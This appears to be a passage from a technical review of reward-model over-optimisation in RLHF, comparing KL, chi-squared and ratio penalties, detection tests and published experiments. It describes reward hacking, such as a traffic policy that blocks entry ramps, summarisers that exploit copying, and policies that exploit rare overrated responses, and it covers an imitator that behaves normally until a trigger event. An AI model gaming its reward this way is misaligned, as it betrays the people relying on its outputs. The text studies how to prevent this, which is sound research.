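*The perils of optimizing learned reward functions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, traces the problem to ordinary learning theory's assumption that the distribution is the same in training and in use. Tang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that their coverage coefficient is finite. Their bound also requires the reward model's mean squared error against r*, and they note that preference labels usually don't reveal this error.

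To limit errors on unseen responses, a developer needs information or judgement beyond the comparisons, and setting p to 0.1 doesn't provide it. She might know that true rewards lie within a certain range, or believe that similar responses have similar rewards. She could also make the penalty depend directly on coverage.

### Which comparisons count?

Even when the data include the responses in question, only the relevant comparisons count towards n. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, considers two possible worlds whose true rewards differ only on a small share of prompts. Comparisons on other prompts don't help to tell the worlds apart, so only about that share of randomly chosen comparisons is relevant. Suppose the share is 1%, and on those prompts judges prefer one answer by 60 to 40 in the first world and the other answer by 60 to 40 in the second. Bringing p down to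 0.1 then takes about 40 relevant comparisons, or about 4,000 random ones. A developer who could recognise the relevant prompts in advance would need to pay for only the 40.

The prompts in the data can also differ from those that users send. Tang and colleagues show that their coverage coefficient is at most the product of one coefficient for the change in prompts and another for the change in responses. If medical questions make up 1% of the labelled prompts but 25% of those in use, the first coefficient is 2.6, so the guarantee on the reward error is 2.6 times weaker even if the policy has not changed.

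Developers can improve the reward model by choosing what to label. Zhu and colleagues suggest looking for pairs of responses whose feature differences are least covered by the existing comparisons. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) simulates a method that selects both the conversations and the people who judge them. In one setting, where the method's model of the reward was wrong, its mean squared error was 0.61, against 1.57 for random selection. Selecting only the conversations gave 0.66 and selecting only the judges gave 1.14, so most of the benefit came from selecting the conversations.

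Selection also changes the detection calculation. The developer has to consider how much evidence each comparison gives about the shift she fears, not just the total number of comparisons or the number on the right topic. In the length example, a pair of answers of equal length would give no evidence about the slope or the bend.

### When the judges are biased

Gaikwad meant the two worlds to represent biased judges, but the test can't detect this bias. In the first world, judges on the difficult prompts favour the truly better answer with a probability slightly above one half. In the second, that probability is below one half by the same amount. But the better answer is also different in the second world, so judges favour the same answer equally often in both, and the comparisons are identical. Gaikwad derives an error bound that falls as comparisons accumulate, but under this labelling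 rule p stays at 0.5 however many there are.

A detection test cannot reveal a bias that all the judges share. Suppose copied and rewritten summaries are equally good, but judges favor copied ones by 0.5 log-odds. Their comparisons are exactly what unbiased judges would produce if copied summaries were better by 0.5. The test can show whether r̂ correctly describes the judges' choices, but not whether those choices reflect r*.

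More data of this kind makes the developer's position worse. With 400 comparisons, she estimates that copying is worth about 0.5 and, at p = 0.2, allows for an error of about 0.17. With 40,000, she allows for an error of only about 0.017, although her estimate is still wrong by 0.5. An economist whose data came from a faulty instrument would have the same problem, but economists can at least check their forecasts against later events.

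*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) examines the related problem of learning a reward from people's demonstrations using a slightly wrong model of how people behave. In the worst case, an arbitrarily small mistake in that model can cause a large error in the reward. Under an additional assumption about the shape of human behaviour, the reward error is at most proportional to the mistake. In experiments with several biases, the reward error fell as the model of people improved. The worst case is not inevitable, but a developer needs evidence about her judges to know how far she is from it.

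She can get such evidence from people who don't share the bias, such as researchers who know about the copying problem and could carefully relabel some of the pairs. The n in the detection formula is then the number of careful labels, because only these bear on the fear that ordinary judges are wrong. A hundred careful labels would permit a shift of 0.34 at p = 0.2, however many ordinary labels the developer already had. This assumes that the researchers are unbiased, and no test on their labels alone can confirm that.

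### Comparing the policy's own answers

A developer can commission new data about the specific answers she is worried about, whereas Anderson and colleagues' decision-maker has no way to resolve her doubts.

In the length example, the 440 original comparisons left a standard error of 0.075 on the bend and led to a radius of 7.8 nats at p = 0.2. Suppose the developer trains the policy to that distance and then has judges compare 100 random pairs of the policy's answers. If r̂ is right, the standard error drops to about 0.028. Getting the same improvement from the reference policy's answers would take about 2,650 more comparisons. The new pairs are much more informative because a slight bend barely changes the reward for extra length among answers of ordinary length but changes it greatly among very long ones.

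The benefit is even larger for responses missing from the original data. A policy at 3.4 nats gives the one-in-a-million response 29% of the time, so about 41 of 100 random pairs of its answers would include that response exactly once. Those 41 pairs would limit the error at p = 0.2 to about 0.5, whereas the 64,832 comparisons of the reference policy's answers had probably set no limit.

A detection test is therefore more useful for checking a policy after limited training than for choosing a radius beforehand. The developer would train until the policy had moved a few nats, collect comparisons of the new answers, recalculate the permitted errors and decide whether to continue. Ziegler and colleagues already followed the first part of this routine in their online runs, where they repeatedly retrained the reward model. But their labellers still rewarded copying, and new labels from the same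 people would not have revealed the mistake. Each retrained reward model may also push the policy towards another kind of answer that nobody has compared, so one reassuring test doesn't cover the next stage of training.

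## When is relative entropy the wrong measure of reward error?

Until new comparisons arrive, the developer relies on a limit, usually in KL divergence, on how far the policy can move from the reference policy. Whether this limits the damage from a wrong reward depends on how reward errors are distributed over the reference policy's responses, especially how often the largest errors occur.

### What a KL limit can guarantee

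Write Δ = r̂ − r* for the amount by which the learned reward overrates a response, and m for its average under π_ref. Suppose Δ is sub-Gaussian with scale s, which roughly means that large errors are no more common than they would be under a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The exact condition is

log E_ref[exp((Δ − m)/b)] ≤ s²/(2b²) for every b > 0.

The duality behind the performance floor then gives, for a policy K nats from the reference and any b,

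E_π[Δ] − m ≤ bK + b log E_ref[exp((Δ − m)/b)] ≤ bK + s²/(2b).

The right-hand side is smallest at b = s/√(2K), which leaves

E_π[Δ] − E_ref[Δ] ≤ s√(2K).

With s = 0.3, a policy that moves 10 nats raises the average overrating by at most 1.34. If r̂ has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the optimal policy gains 4.47 in learned reward at that distance, so at least 3.13 of the gain is real. This guaranteed gain grows as √K, so a developer who trusted the bound would never have a reason to stop optimising. That doesn't fit the results of Stiennon and colleagues, whose summaries got worse under heavy optimisation.

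But s can be much larger than the standard deviation of the error. Suppose r̂ overrates one response in a million by 1 and scores the rest correctly. The standard deviation of Δ is then 0.001, but the smallest s that meets the condition is 0.19. A developer who checked the reward model on a few thousand of the reference policy's responses would probably see no error.

### Heavy tails

No finite s exists if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential in x. Financial returns are a standard example. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can then get arbitrarily high learned reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence.

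Their proof builds such a policy by raising the total probability of outcomes above a threshold t to c/t, for some constant c, and otherwise keeping the reference policy's proportions. Suppose the chance that r̂ overrates a response by more than t is 1/t³ for t ≥ 1, and that the errors are independent of the true reward. With c = 10, the results are as follows.

| Threshold t | Share of responses overrated by more than t | KL (nats) | Gain in learned reward | Gain in true reward |
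|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 15 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 15 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 15 | 0 |

Errors above t average 1.5t, so the gain stays at 15 as the overrated responses become rarer. The KL divergence is roughly their share times the logarithm of how much more common the policy makes them. The logarithm grows too slowly to offset the shrinking share, so the divergence falls. If the errors were normal with the same standard deviation, 0.87, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats could raise the average overrating by only 0.02.

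Holding the KL divergence at a fixed target doesn't help. Kwa and colleagues expect such a policy to use the allowed divergence to exploit ever more extreme reward errors while its other responses get worse. Capping the reward prevents unlimited exploitation, but if the true reward also has a heavy tail, as a trader's profits do, the cap itself misspecifies the reward.

Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite result for cases where the error and the true reward are independent and both have light tails. If the true reward also has no upper limit, its expected value under the optimal policy grows without limit as β falls to zero. For example, if both are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for the true reward and s for the error, the optimal policy raises the expected true reward by 1/β and the expected error by s²/β. Even with s = 3, when nine tenths of the gain in learned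 reward is error, lowering β always raises the expected true reward.

Independence is doing most of the work here. Kwa and colleagues give an example where the true reward has a standard normal distribution, and r̂ is exactly right except on mediocre responses, those with a true reward between −1 and 1. There it has a normal error with a mean of zero and a variance of 4. The highest learned rewards then come almost entirely from mediocre responses with lucky errors. If the developer accepts only responses above some threshold of learned reward, their average true reward settles at 1 as she raises the threshold. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among mediocre responses a better one still needs less luck to pass.)

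They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normal, as were the Pythia model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify. A search for strings that Starling overrated found little worth exploiting, since outputting the best one 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average learned reward by about 0.02.

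A light-tailed reward suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are light-tailed, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings. Still, heavy tails look like a poor explanation for the over-optimisation that researchers have seen. Kwa and colleagues think the errors more likely depend on the true reward, as they do in the example with mediocre responses.

### Bounding the error by its standard deviation

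Another measure of movement needs only the standard deviation of the error, which is easier to estimate than s. Let w = π/π_ref, the factor by which training has made a response more common. The chi-squared divergence of the policy from the reference is χ² = E_ref[(w − 1)²], or C² − 1 in terms of Tang and colleagues' coverage coefficient. If Δ has standard deviation ε under π_ref, a version of their coverage bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

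E_π[Δ] − E_ref[Δ] = E_ref[(w − 1)(Δ − m)] ≤ ε√χ².

This holds for heavy-tailed errors too, as long as their variance is finite. For the last policy in the table above, the KL divergence is 0.0003 nats but the chi-squared divergence is 100 million.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) turn this into a training method, χPO, in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. It changes one line of DPO, replacing log w with w + log w, where w is a response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. This penalises both the KL and χ² divergences. The KL part keeps every response's probability above zero, which DPO's algebra requires. If rewards span a range of R, the combined penalty lets no response become more than 1 + R/β times as common as under the reference model, while KL alone allows up to e^(R/β) times. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, those limits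 are 21 and 485 million.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible responses and n comparisons drawn from the reference policy. With n = 1,000, the reference policy gives a safe response half the time and each of two rare responses once in 2,000 times. The safe response is worth 0.5, one rare response is worth 1, and the other two responses are worth 0. There is a 14% chance that no comparison includes either rare response, and the reward model may then confuse the two. If it does, KL-penalised training with β = 0.05 would give the worthless rare response 96% of the time, for an average true reward of 0.02. The combined penalty would give it 0.5% of the time, for an average true reward of 0.50. Raising β to 0.1 would lower the 96% to 13%, but they also construct a more elaborate problem in which no β works well.

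Huang and colleagues prove that, with a suitable β, χPO falls short of any chosen comparison policy by at most an amount proportional to √(C²/n), where C² now measures how well the data cover that policy. Guarantees for ordinary DPO depend instead on the worst-covered policy that training could have produced. χPO's guarantee assumes the Bradley–Terry model, and its constant grows exponentially with the range of rewards. The best β depends on quantities the developer doesn't know, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose it from data. In their summarisation tests, χPO was much less sensitive than DPO to the choice of β. After two epochs at β = 0.005, χPO's summaries beat the baseline 53% of the time, compared with 3% for DPO's.

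Detection errors can be used to set ε. At p = 0.2, n comparisons of random reference responses allow a standard deviation of about 1.68√(2/n), as long as the errors are modest. For 64,832 comparisons, this is 0.009. That value reproduces the permitted shifts calculated earlier for kinds of response that make up between one in ten and one in 10,000 responses, whereas no single β could reproduce them all.

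The resulting radius is small. If r̂ is normal with a standard deviation of 1, a KL-penalised policy at K nats has a chi-squared divergence of e^(2K) − 1, so its guaranteed gain is

√(2K) − 0.009√(e^(2K) − 1).

This peaks at about 2.3 when K is 3.7 nats and disappears by 6 nats. A hundred times as many comparisons would move the peak only to 5.8 nats. With the smooth-curve model of answer length, the same data allowed more than 1,100 nats. But most of the loss that even the smaller radius allows for comes from responses so rare that the comparisons probably include none of them, and the limit on ε for those responses is only a guess.

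### Learned rewards that correlate with the true one

A developer may find it easier to say how well r̂ tracks the true reward than how large its errors are. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a reasonable substitute for the true reward as one that correlates positively with it, with correlation ρ, over the behaviour of a base policy. It defines reward hacking as occurring when a policy trained on the substitute earns less true reward than the base policy. In one example, a traffic simulation rewards average speed, which goes with shorter journey times among ordinary drivers. A trained policy raised the average by having its cars block the motorway's entry ramps, so that traffic already on the motorway moved freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

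Their main theorem follows from the same inequality as before. Let z and z* be the learned and true rewards, shifted and scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. Then z − ρz* has variance 1 − ρ², so

E_π[z*] ≥ (1/ρ) { E_π[z] − √((1 − ρ²)χ²) }.

This suggests subtracting λ√χ² from the learned reward, where λ is √(1 − ρ²) times the learned reward's standard deviation. A correlation ρ of 0.9 gives a λ of 0.44 standard deviations, and 0.99 gives 0.14. A developer could measure ρ, and so set λ, by having careful judges score a sample of the base policy's responses.

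If r̂ is normally distributed, policies trained with a KL penalty lose this guarantee by a KL divergence of 1.4 nats at ρ = 0.9 and 2.9 nats at ρ = 0.99, well short of the 6 to 10 nats in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments. Choosing the policy with the chi-squared penalty instead raises the best guaranteed gain in true reward at ρ = 0.9 from 0.48 to 0.72 standard deviations.

Laidlaw and colleagues also have the penalty compare how often the trained policy and the base policy visit each combination of situation and action, instead of comparing only the actions they choose in each situation. An agent that takes many steps can choose nearly the same actions as the base policy in each situation and still end up in very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes care, giving slightly less insulin each time took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. They estimate the difference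 in visits with a second network trained to tell the two policies apart. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two comparisons are the same.

In the diabetes simulation, penalizing situations and actions together, rather than actions alone, mattered much more than the choice of divergence. The base policy scored −72.6 (in thousands). Policies penalized on actions alone scored −74.8 with chi-squared and −73.4 with KL, while policies penalized on both scored −47.6 with chi-squared and −48.9 with KL. In the language-model test, where a larger reward model stood in for the true reward, the base policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. Training with a chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94, and training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81. A well-tuned KL penalty therefore gave most of the benefit, although chi-squared worked over a wider range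 of coefficients.

### Capping the ratio

The developer can also limit w directly. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer, which ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution. No action then becomes more than 1/q times as common as before. If an action's hidden cost is never negative, its average therefore rises by at most the same factor:

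E_π[cost] = E_ref[w × cost] ≤ E_ref[cost]/q.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that a quantilizer that uses the top 10% has at most ten times the expected cost of its base distribution, and that no other strategy with that guarantee has higher expected utility. The feared reward errors are then all those whose average cost under the base distribution is small, even if a few actions account for most of that cost.

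With normally distributed rewards, a top-1% quantilizer gains 2.67 standard deviations at a KL divergence of 4.6 nats. The KL-optimal policy gains 3.03 at the same divergence, so capping the probability ratio to the base policy reduces the gain by about an eighth.

The guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution. Taylor also found that quantilizers behave badly in repeated games. Text generation has a similar problem if the developer caps the increase in each token's probability separately, because a policy that doubles the probability of every token in a 100-token answer makes the whole answer 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely.

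To compare the three measures, consider the error of 1 on a one-in-a-million response and a policy that gives that response one time in ten. That policy's average error is 0.1.

| Measure of movement | Value for this policy | What the developer must know about the error | Resulting bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 1.1 nats | Sub-Gaussian scale, 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 10,000 | Standard deviation, 0.001 | 0.10 |
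| Largest ratio | 100,000 | Average, 0.000001 | 0.10 |

All three bounds are correct, but the KL bound depends on s, the hardest number to find. A developer who used the standard deviation instead of s would get a bound of 0.0015, far below the real error.

Statisticians have a family that connects these measures, the Cressie–Read divergences:

(E_ref[wᵃ] − 1)/(a(a − 1)).

The divergence with power a approaches KL divergence as a approaches 1, equals half the chi-squared divergence at a = 2, and is dominated by the largest ratio when a is very large. By Hölder's inequality, limiting this divergence protects against errors Δ for which the average of |Δ| to the power a/(a − 1) is bounded. This is the average of |Δ| cubed at a = 1.5, the average of |Δ| squared at a = 2, and close to the average of |Δ| itself when a is large. The economists Pascal Maenhout, Andrea Vedolin and Hao Xing generalised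 Hansen and Sargent's theory by using this family of divergences instead of relative entropy to restrain the adversary. As a result, the investor in their model has pessimism that varies over time.

### Regret instead of value

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* corrects the reward instead of limiting how far the policy moves. It measures reward error by Wasserstein distance, the average amount rewards must change to turn one distribution of rewards into another. For a single prompt, this lets the adversary change the responses' mean rewards by a total of at most W.

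The adversary wants to maximise regret, the shortfall from the best policy under the changed rewards. If it raises the reward of response i by the whole of W, the best policy gets r̂ᵢ + W, while the developer's policy gains only Wπᵢ from the change. The worst-case regret is therefore

W + max over i of (r̂ᵢ − Wπᵢ) − E_π[r̂].

The adversary picks a response that r̂ scores highly but the policy rarely gives. The developer does best to give each lower-ranked response a probability of (r̂ᵢ − t)/W if r̂ᵢ is above a threshold t, and to give the remaining probability to the top response. As W grows, t falls and more responses get some probability.

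Let A, B and C again have learned rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Here is how the policy compares with one that maximises the worst-case reward.

| W | Best worst-case reward: A, B, C | Smallest worst-case regret: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0, 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0.25, 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.08, 0.33, 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.23, 0.33, 0.43 |

The regret policy keeps the learned ranking at every W. The paper proves that if the true reward ranks the responses in the same order as r̂, this policy always earns at least as much true reward as the other one. The theorem doesn't apply when the learned ranking is wrong, as it was for copied summaries.

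The set of feared errors also ignores how common a response is. A very fearful developer therefore spreads probability evenly over every possible response, and for a language model nearly all of those are gibberish. Under a KL or chi-squared penalty, she would instead end up at the reference policy, which writes readable sentences. The practical algorithm avoids the uniform spread because it starts from the reference policy and only adjusts the rewards of responses the model produces. It also did better in the paper's tests than maximising the worst case.

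### When the reference policy is an imitation

Staying near the reference policy is safe only if the reference policy is safe. The reference policy usually imitates human writing, and Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a policy with a small KL divergence from an imitator can still diverge greatly from the people it imitates. Suppose those people never take some action and the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. If the imitator otherwise matches them, their KL divergence from it is only about 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL divergence from the imitator, but infinite KL divergence from the people.

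Their main result concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable pattern of behaviour and gives simpler ones more weight. One such pattern is that people act normally until some unprecedented event, and from then on do whatever maximises the reward. Past behaviour can't rule this out, because the event has not yet occurred. If the extra clause takes 100 bits to program, the imitator must assign the pattern a probability of at least about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Once the event happens, a policy can follow the pattern for the rest of its existence at a total KL divergence of at most about 69 nats, which is a lot for one short answer but very little for an agent that works for months.

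More demonstrations hardly help, because even a long record leaves out some simple events. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. No language model is an ideal Bayesian, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. But they found that Mixtral, an open model, tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and that training with a KL penalty exploited this, with results they call bad but not catastrophic.

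They propose a different reference policy that asks for help when it is unsure what a person would do. They don't blame the choice of KL divergence, and think other measures can be much worse. If a policy moves 1% of its probability to a disastrous action that the reference policy would never take, the total variation distance is only 0.01, while the KL divergence is infinite.

### What remains in favour of KL

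A chi-squared penalty would restrain Cohen and colleagues' policy much more strongly, since the ratio w could reach 2¹⁰⁰, but it restrains good discoveries just as strongly. Even if the one-in-a-million response is excellent, the combined penalty at β = 0.05 limits its probability to 21 in a million. KL-penalised training can make that response the usual answer, which is what a developer wants when she has good reason to trust the reward.

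KL divergence is also much easier to estimate than the chi-squared divergence, because it averages log-ratios instead of the ratios themselves, which are products over tokens. In the normal example at 10 nats, a typical response from the policy has a ratio of about 22,000, but the average ratio is 485 million. Nearly all of that average comes from responses too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary size, so a developer relying on the estimate would think the policy had moved far less than it had.

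Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian reading also applies only to KL, so a developer who wants the penalty to preserve variety has a reason to keep some KL even if she relies on chi-squared for caution. Huang and colleagues' guarantee is the same for any positive KL weight up to the chi-squared weight, so she can choose the KL weight within that range for variety alone.

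## What do experiments show about pessimism and over-optimisation?

The theoretical bounds cover the worst reward errors that a developer is willing to allow for. Finding out how soon the true reward falls in an ordinary training run takes experiments, which are expensive because people have to judge many different policies. Most researchers therefore use a second, larger reward model instead of people.

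Gao, Schulman and Hilton set the pattern for later experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and optimised GPT-3 policies against these smaller models. The smaller model's score is the learned reward and the gold score counts as the true reward, so both are known throughout training.

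The experiments used two methods to optimise the learned reward. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, which amounts to a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n nats from that policy. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, and most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty.

### Where the true reward peaks

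Under both methods the gold score rose and later fell, while the learned reward kept rising. Writing d for √KL, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

R = d(a − bd) for best-of-n, and R = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. They chose the first formula from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The second formula can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite.

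The peaks are where the derivatives equal zero, which means a − 2bd = 0 for best-of-n and a − b log d − b = 0 for reinforcement learning.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| KL at the peak | a²/(4b²) | e^(2a/b − 2) |
| Gain in true reward at the peak | a²/(4b) | b e^(a/b − 1) |
| KL at which the gain is gone | 4 times the peak | 7.4 times the peak |
| Share of the peak gain left at half the peak KL | 91% | 95% |
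| Share left at twice the peak KL | 83% | 92% |

The best-of-n curve is a√K − bK at a KL divergence of K nats. A developer who believes that reward error grows in proportion to KL maximises an expression of the same form, σ√(2K) − csK, and her matching penalty coefficient β is cs. Here b corresponds to cs, and a developer could estimate it from a measured curve. If the learned reward rises as a′√K, with a′ larger than a, the coefficient that stops optimisation at the curve's peak is β = a′b/a.

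The last two rows of the table show that choosing a radius that misses the peak by a factor of two does little harm. In the length example, lowering the detection error probability from 0.2 to 0.1 changed the radius by a factor of 2.3, so the choice of probability is less critical than it looked. An error by a factor of ten would still be serious.

Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their policies could be optimised further before the gold score fell. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, the reward models did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped a lot, but training for four passes over the same comparisons did not help.

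Reinforcement learning also used far more KL than best-of-n to make the same progress, so a KL radius found with one method can't be used with the other.

If the errors were independent normal noise, the gold score would never fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the reward model's failures on unfamiliar answers. In that case, fresh comparisons should help. They calculate, but did not test, that refitting the reward model k times along the way would add b·d·log k to the gold score if a and b stayed the same in each round. The gold score would then peak at k² times the original KL, or four times for two rounds.

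### A penalty or an early stop?

In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty for a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A higher penalty made training settle sooner, at a point that a run without a penalty would have passed through, so the penalty acted like early stopping.

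At a given KL, the penalised policies scored higher on the small learned reward model, but their gold scores were no better, so all of the extra reward was error. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. If it holds generally, β protects a developer only by limiting how far the policy moves from the reference model, and she could limit that by other means.

Gao and colleagues point out that using a gold model to supply the labels leaves out any difference between the labels and what people actually want. If their gold model had scored copied sentences highly, the copying summariser would have counted as a success. The gold and learned models were also both built on GPT-3, so they may have shared blind spots that people don't have. If they did, the experiment understates over-optimisation.

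The curve also appears when the judge isn't a gold reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to judge policies trained directly on comparisons, as in DPO. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but didn't prevent over-optimisation.

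### How far can more comparisons take a policy?

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve changes with the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, every response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. Comparisons then say nothing about a response that nobody compared, so a policy can gain only by choosing among the responses in the data. With M comparisons there are at most 2M of these, and a share q of them would suit any given prompt. The best of m independent normal draws beats the average by at most about σ√(2 log m). Combining this with the usual KL bound gives

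gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2qM)}).

The useful radius therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If q is 1%, 64,832 comparisons support at most 7.2 nats, and a hundred times as many support at most 11.8. The provably achievable radius grows half as fast, by 2.3 nats for each hundredfold increase. The guarantee based on chi-squared divergence improved at nearly the same rate, from 3.7 nats to 5.8.

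In the smooth-curve model of answer length, by contrast, the radius grew in proportion to the number of comparisons. The smooth curve lets a reward model extrapolate to any length, while independent rewards don't let it extrapolate at all.

Real reward models looked closer to the second case. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and tested them with best-of-n on 128 new prompts. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the height of the peak, compared with 80% for a curve in √M and 57% for a straight line in M. The shape persisted when random noise changed a third of the labels.

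These fits leave some room for doubt. A curve in log M fit almost as well for the smallest model, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The fits also describe the height of the peak, but a developer choosing a radius needs to know its location. Aouad and colleagues also trained no policies and used no human judges. Still, these results give a developer who has collected ten times as many comparisons little reason to multiply her radius by ten.

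### Pessimistic methods against plain training

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* benchmarks several cautious methods against ordinary training. The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the prompts came from Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness conversations, and a larger reward model supplied the gold score. The learned reward agreed with the gold score on 85.7% of pairs. Each figure below is an average over five runs, taken when the gold score peaked.

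| Method | Gain in gold score | Gain in learned reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| Ensemble, mean score | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Ensemble, mean less disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Worst-case regret, simple version | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
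| Worst-case regret, full version | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |

The baselines were PPO and GRPO, which scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. Maximising the worst-case reward gave a third less improvement than PPO. Minimising regret, which compares a policy with the best one under the same worst-case reward, did much better, but its simple version still did worse than both baselines. The full version beat GRPO by 13%. Unlike the simple version, it spreads its correction over several sampled answers and allows for larger reward errors as the policy moves away from its starting point.

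That last feature fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the learned reward becomes less reliable with distance. The full version also relied on the gold model, which a developer might lack, to help set the initial size of the feared error, tune the remaining settings and identify the peak. KL was logged but never penalised in these runs, so the benchmark can't show whether a well-chosen β would have done as well.

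The ensembles did worse than PPO with a single reward model. Subtracting their disagreement raised the peak gold score only from 0.94 to 1.00, and the learned reward at that peak was still 1.7 higher than the gold score. The members may have mostly made the same mistakes, though poorly chosen settings could also explain the result. A 2023 study by Jacob Eisenstein and others had similarly concluded that such ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

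### When the error really is noise

Ensembles should be more useful against errors that their members don't share. Banerjee and colleagues tested a penalty on movement away from the reference policy that is larger where scores vary more. They used three language models. For GPT-2, they measured the spread of scores from ten reward models and treated the score from a separate, larger reward model as the truth. For Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, they asked commercial language models to give each answer a range of scores, drew the training reward at random from that range, and treated its midpoint as the truth.

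For each of seven pairings, they trained 80 policies with the ordinary penalty and 80 with their own. The average true reward was statistically the same, but with their penalty the variance was 2.5 to 9 times smaller and fewer policies ended up worse than the reference policy.

| Policy and source of reward | Worse than the reference, ordinary penalty | Worse than the reference, variance-aware penalty |
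|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ensemble | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 24% |

In the six pairings with commercial models, the reward error was designed to be random noise around the true reward, so there was no bias for a policy to exploit. The policies also hardly improved. If their rewards were roughly normally distributed, the published means, variances and failure rates imply an average gain of about a fifth of a point or less on a scale of 1 to 100. The experiment therefore supports caution to guard against an unlucky training run, but provides little evidence about heavy optimisation against a reward that is wrong in a consistent direction.

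Any method of this kind needs a reliable measure of uncertainty. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, get one from conformal prediction, which uses a model's errors on held-out examples to put intervals around its new predictions. GRPO then gives less weight to uncertain rewards. On three public preference datasets, they report better-calibrated reward models, less exploitation of the reward and better answers than with standard GRPO. But standard conformal intervals are reliable only for data like the held-out examples, and training moves the policy's outputs away from those, so anyone using the intervals to set θ would need to recalibrate them as the policy changed.

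### What human raters preferred

Zou and colleagues tested their method with human raters, using questions from MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. One group supplied the ratings used to choose among candidate answers, and another group judged the chosen answers. The version that picks the least disputed answer among those rated near the top did best.

| | Picking by mean rating | Picking cautiously |
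|---|---|---|
| Average human score, all prompts | 7.56 | 8.08 |
| Standard deviation across raters | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Average score on the worst tenth of prompts | 6.73 | 7.62 |
| Average human score, most disputed fifth of prompts | 7.62 | 8.34 |

The rise in the average is surprising, because a rule that gives up some average rating for agreement should lower the average if the first group's ratings are accurate. If both rules used the same ratings, the most likely explanation is selection bias. When raters disagree widely, it is more likely that the answer with the highest mean just happened to get generous raters. In that case, the cautious rule corrects for overrated answers as well as avoiding controversial ones.

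The same rule gave different results when reward models scored the answers. For answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the average reward on MT-Bench fell from 4.53 to 4.46, while the measure of risk fell from 6.50 to 5.29.

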